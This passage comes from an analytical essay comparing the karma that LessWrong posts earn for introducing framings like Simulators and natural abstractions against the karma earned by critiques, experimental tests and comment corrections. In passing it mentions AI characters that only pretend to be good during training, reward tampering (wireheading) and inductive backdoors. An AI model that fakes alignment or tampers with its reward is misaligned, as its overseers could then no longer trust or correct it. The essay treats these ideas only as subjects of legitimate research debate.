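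Other replies did much worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through the list at length. The user nsokolsky disputed the claim that an AI could destroy humanity without trial and error. In *Thoughts on 'List of Lethalities'*, Lawsen (2022) wrote down his reactions as he read.

| Reply to *AGI Ruin* | Published in 2022 | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 19 June | 900 | 223 |
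| Mowshowitz | 13 June | 165 | 50 |
| nsokolsky | 13 June | 137 | 72 |
| Lawsen | 17 August | 27 | 0 |

Lawsen's figures are from October 2025 and the others from August 2025. His low score isn't evidence of unfairness, because he said that he wasn't an alignment researcher, wrote in the style of tweets and mainly hoped to encourage others to try the same exercise. Christiano's reply got 33 times as much karma as Lawsen's, while *AGI Ruin* got only 4% more than Christiano's. In this case, karma depended far more on who replied and how well than on whether the post was a reply.

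Christiano also had an audience waiting for an answer to Yudkowsky. One commenter had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky and was happy to find that many of them matched Christiano's. Readers like this can reward a post for making corrections they had not published themselves. Another reader liked Christiano's post more than almost anything else on the subject, but noticed that it lacked Yudkowsky's rhetorical force and was a little sad that the more forceful piece drew more attention.

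### Critics of natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, proposed that the physical world can be summarised well and that very different minds will settle on roughly the same summaries. A gas contains a huge number of molecules, for example, but a few quantities such as temperature and pressure predict most of its effects on distant objects. If this "natural abstraction hypothesis" is true, an AI might learn many of the concepts people use, which could make alignment easier.

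Wentworth announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis on 6 April 2021. On 16 March 2023, three other researchers published *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique that takes 45 minutes to read. They wrote out formal proofs of several of his results and criticised the project's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. In February 2026, LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page listed the announcement with 168 points and 41 comments, and the critique with 246 points and 26 comments. Nate Soares's review of Wentworth's research, published 12 days after the critique, had 175 points and 18 comments.

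So two critical posts outscored the announcement of the project they criticised. The critique also seems to have worked as a correction. Wentworth replied in the comments that he basically agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support, and said he had been overexcited when he made one of them. Soares said he had persuaded Wentworth of another point in conversation, after several failed attempts to explain it.

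Less prominent critics got less karma. Charlie Steiner argued in December 2022 that there are too many natural abstractions for the idea to help much, and his post had 37 points. Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) had 25 points, though it drew 21 comments, nearly as many as the long critique. The three researchers also published a mathematical appendix a minute after their critique. It had 48 points and no comments. Few readers may have been able to follow it, but many people also skip appendices for other reasons.

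### Arguments about *Simulators* and tests of it

The posts that followed *Simulators* show the difference between arguing about a framing and testing it. Beth Barnes, who later led the evaluation organisation METR, wrote about confusions the framing causes, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research nonprofit Redwood Research described two problems with it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argued that predicting text can require more intelligence than writing it. For example, a person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes.

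Other authors looked for experimental evidence. Robert_AIZI published early results on whether language models follow false equations with more false ones, then a report on "incorrectness cascades", then *I was Wrong, Simulator Theory is Real*, and finally a corrected report. In March 2026 Roger Dearnaley published two long posts on experimental evidence for the theory. The table uses June 2026 figures from *Simulator Theory*, another LessWrong page that lists posts on one subject.

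| Post | Author and date | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulators* | janus, 2 September 2022 | 713 | 170 |
| *'simulator' framing and confusions about LLMs* | Barnes, 31 December 2022 | 104 | 11 |
| *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* | Greenblatt, 17 February 2023 | 79 | 13 |
| *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* | Yudkowsky, 8 April 2023 | 429 | 100 |
| *Early Results* on false equations | Robert_AIZI, 30 March 2023 | 14 | 0 |
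| *Incorrectness Cascades* | Robert_AIZI, 14 April 2023 | 19 | 0 |
| *I was Wrong, Simulator Theory is Real* | Robert_AIZI, 26 April 2023 | 75 | 7 |
| *Incorrectness Cascades (Corrected)* | Robert_AIZI, 9 May 2023 | 9 | 0 |
| *Experimental Evidence*, Part 1 | Dearnaley, 23 March 2026 | 25 | 0 |
| *Experimental Evidence*, Part 2 | Dearnaley, 23 March 2026 | 21 | 0 |

The five reports of results or evidence had 9–25 points and no comments, while the three posts that argued against the framing had 79–429 points. Barnes, Greenblatt and Yudkowsky were better known than Robert_AIZI and Dearnaley, which could explain much of the difference. But fame can't explain why Robert_AIZI's admission of error got 75 points and the corrected report only 9. The admission had a simple story and a clear conclusion in its title, and readers could appreciate it without studying the method. They may also have lost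 interest by the time the corrected report came out 13 days later.

The page also lists some high-scoring posts that extended *Simulators*. In *The Waluigi Effect*, Cleo Nardo argued that training a model to play a good character makes it easier to bring out the opposite character. That post had 646 points and 188 comments. *Cyborgism*, which proposed using language models to extend human researchers' thinking, had 339 points. Only four posts on the page had more than 300 points, and three of them, including *Simulators*, introduced a named concept. The fourth was Yudkowsky's correction, which offered the word "predictor" as a replacement.

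Experimental work can earn high karma too. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025, had 153 points, six times as many as Dearnaley's first post. The paper reports new experiments and also names its findings, so it's hard to tell whether the experiments or the names attracted the votes.

### What else differs between the posts

Comparing posts by the same author removes most of the effect of fame. The table uses figures from February 2026 for Wentworth and June 2026 for the others.

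| Author | Framing or proposal | Karma | Later work on the subject | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Project announcement, April 2021 | 168 | *Computing Natural Abstractions*, April 2021 | 41 |
| Wentworth | Project announcement, April 2021 | 168 | Project update, September 2021 | 88 |
| janus | *Simulators*, September 2022 | 713 | *Simulacra are Things*, January 2023 | 64 |
| Dearnaley | *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, January 2024 | 49 | *Experimental Evidence*, Part 1, March 2026 | 25 |

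The earlier post got more karma in every pair. Wentworth's first calculations came out only nine days after he announced the project, so a change in the site's readership can't explain why they got a quarter of the announcement's karma. Dearnaley's *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, subtitled "a New Metaphor", got twice as much karma as the post on experimental evidence.

These comparisons favour framings partly because of how the pairs are found. *Simulators* attracts attention today because it was a hit, and an author's next post after a hit will usually score lower, whatever its kind. People also write follow-ups mainly about ideas that somebody noticed, so failed framings rarely appear in a pair. The page on simulator theory lists at least seven failed framings with one point each, including *The Fractal Hypothesis* and *Karpenchuk's Theory*. A new theory from an unknown author can score lower than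 any of the tests in the earlier table.

Length doesn't separate the higher-scoring posts from the lower-scoring ones. By LessWrong's estimates, *Simulators* takes 41 minutes to read, the critique of natural abstractions 45, Dearnaley's first post 53, and Yudkowsky's correction 3. Dearnaley's 68-minute essay on how hard alignment is, published less than two weeks before the posts on evidence, had 52 points.

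A post's age affects its karma more than one might expect. *Simulators* rose 14% in its third to fifth years, from 631 points in April 2025 to 719 in September 2026, according to LessWrong's list for the month it came out. *AGI Ruin* rose from 929 in April 2025 to 981 in June 2026, according to LessWrong's list for early June 2022. Between April and August 2025, *AGI Ruin* gained 11 points and Christiano's reply gained 2, so the original may be slowly pulling ahead.

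Follow-ups can also keep gaining karma. The critique of natural abstractions had 214 points in a May 2025 copy of LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, and it had gained another 32 points, or 15%, by February 2026. *Simulators* took about twice as long to grow by a similar share.

Hand-picked cases can refute a sweeping claim, such as that corrections never reach the top of LessWrong, but they can't show the average difference between framings and follow-ups because they aren't a random sample. The contrast between arguments and tests is worth checking in a larger sample, especially since the leading follow-ups in the annual Review were also mostly arguments.

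### Corrections in the comments

Critics often correct a post in its comments, and comparing only posts would miss those corrections. A recent example is the discussion of *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay published on 11 June 2025. According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the essay begins much like *Simulators*, by explaining how language models learn to predict text, and then applies that idea to AI assistants. In its account, the training text contained no helpful AI assistant when companies first asked models to play one, so the character's personality was largely undefined. Later models filled in the gaps from what people had written about earlier ones.

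In September 2025 the essay had 102 Alignment Forum karma and 107 comments. It was on the front page but not curated. The site displayed a 22% chance that it would finish in the top 50 of the Review for its year.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with nearly all of the essay but disputed the idea that writing about misaligned AI does much to make future models misaligned. He imagined a model with two possible characters, one good and one bad. More text about misalignment might raise the odds of the bad character by about two bits, or a factor of four. Training the model as an assistant then shifts the odds far more. If it shifted them by 20 bits in the other direction, it would divide them by about a million, and the factor of four would hardly matter.

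Someone replied that many characters would behave well during training, including some that were only pretending to be good. Training can't select between characters that behave identically, so what the model has read could still determine which one it becomes. Neither side wrote a post for this exchange, though it addressed the core of the essay's practical message.

Hubinger's comment objecting to the essay had 23 points of Alignment Forum karma, and one by janus had 65, well over half as much as the essay. A comment under a popular post can therefore earn more recognition than a separate follow-up. But only 12 of the 107 comments appeared on the Alignment Forum, because most comments by non-members stay on LessWrong. Hubinger had also added the essay to the Alignment Forum, which gave it more readers.

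Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) later presented the essay's ideas under a new name. It describes language models as simulating a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the AI behaves. Anthropic's researchers claimed no originality, credited janus and nostalgebraist among others, and listed observations that the persona selection model explains. Their follow-up work has a framing's most useful feature, a short name that other people can cite.

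nostalgebraist, who wrote *the void*, also wrote an informal sequel, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, which reported that assistants' personalities seemed to be getting less coherent as the models became more capable. The sequel began as a short note, but LessWrong's podcast narrated it, which means that either moderators curated it or it reached at least 125 karma. Dearnaley's much longer posts on evidence had about 20 points each.

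Some corrections are edits to the original post. On 18 September 2023, more than a year after publishing *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner added a note limiting its argument to training methods that directly reinforce whatever actions earned reward, without planning ahead. Everyone who opens the post now sees that limit, but the edit earned no separate karma for Turner or for anyone who had pointed out the problem.

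Before that note, in September 2022, the user leogao published *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization*, a 4-minute read responding to Turner's essay. "Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward signal. leogao argued that Turner's headline claim was right, but that a system could still learn to wirehead without having reward as its goal. The response had 82 points and 8 comments in September 2026. Other commenters objected that some systems, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, do search for actions that maximise reward. One later complained that Turner's essay was harmful because readers still applied it too widely, even though Turner had conceded its limits in the note at the top.

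### Late comments and agreement votes

Karma sorting is a particular problem under *AGI Ruin*, where a new comment starts below many of the 700 already there. Noosphere89 (2024) avoided this problem by republishing a comment on Yudkowsky's post as a separate post, *My disagreements with "AGI ruin"*. Noosphere89 edited the comment after another user suggested how to format it, and published the new post in September 2024, more than two years after *AGI Ruin*.

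Most late readers of these posts vote without commenting. *Simulators* gained 88 points but only two comments between April 2025 and September 2026. *AGI Ruin* gained 41 points and seven comments between August 2025 and June 2026. Perhaps late readers saw no point in writing comments that few people would read, or perhaps earlier commenters had already made the main objections.

The user who complained that early comments keep the top places also proposed a remedy, which was to rank comments by an estimate of upvotes per view:

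score = (upvotes + a) / (page views since the comment appeared + b)

Here a/b is the average comment's ratio of upvotes to views. Suppose a is 1 and b is 100. An early comment with 40 upvotes from 5,000 page views would score about 0.008, and a later correction with 6 upvotes from 400 views would score 0.014 and rank above it. A new comment would start at 0.01, so it would have a chance to be seen near the middle of the list. The formula still counts everyone who opened the page as having seen the comment. A correction at the bottom would therefore look worse than it was, because many of those people never scrolled that far.

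Separate agreement votes help in a different way, by letting readers upvote criticism they disagree with. Suppose 100 people read a critical comment, 70 think it was worth reading and only 30 are convinced. If they had only one kind of vote and used it to show agreement, the comment would end at −40. With a separate agreement vote, it could have 70 karma and −40 agreement. Since karma sets the order, the comment would stay near the top even though most readers disagreed with it.

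LessWrong's team extended agreement voting to all new comment threads on 24 June 2022, after *AGI Ruin* and Christiano's reply had both appeared. Agreement voting doesn't cover posts, so a reader convinced by a correction in the comments can mark it as right, but can't mark the post as wrong without also voting for less of that kind of writing.

In *J's Shortform*, one commenter said the separate votes helped a lot and suggested further experiments, such as hiding a post's karma for its first few hours or making readers click to see a comment's score. Hiding scores would reduce their influence on the next voter. But the commenter proposed that the site still use those scores to order the list, so hiding them wouldn't help a late comment much.

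### Arguments about a claim and arguments about its name

A framing post gives people both an idea and a word to discuss. In the annual Review, one reviewer wrote that the core thesis of *Simulators* was wrong and had led many people to make confident mistakes. The reviewer took "simulator" to mean something that predicts a process by stepping it forward in time, and doubted that language models work that way internally. For example, a text might contain a scrambled code followed by the message that produced it. The writer started from the message, so simulating the writer wouldn't help a model work backwards from the code.

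Zack M. Davis replied that this missed the point. He accepted that language models are predictors and that janus might have picked a better word, but thought the post had captured the most surprising development in AI in years. Another user blamed the confusion on the difference between simulating a system, which can mean reproducing only its behaviour, and emulating it, which means reproducing its inner workings. A third listed several sentences typical of the framing and gave a correct and a mistaken reading of each.

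The dispute over the word "simulator" led the reviewer to ask what the term predicted if it implied nothing about a model's inner workings, and why it wouldn't apply equally to the game-playing program AlphaZero. One defender answered that AlphaZero can't take the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style, whereas a model trained to predict text can continue in many people's styles. The same defender conceded that the framing was no more accurate than thinking directly about next-word prediction, but said it sometimes expressed the relevant ideas in fewer words, which made larger thoughts easier.

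The name of *the void* drew a similar objection. A commenter who liked the essay found "void" too negative and argued that people also build characters for themselves, around needs that language models lack.

Posts about wording can also earn nearly as much karma as posts about substance. Two days after *AGI Ruin* appeared, Raemon published a 2-minute post insisting that "pivotal acts", a term for drastic steps to prevent an AI catastrophe, had a specific meaning. In August 2025 it had 127 points, 10 fewer than nsokolsky's 15-minute post arguing against one of Yudkowsky's central claims.
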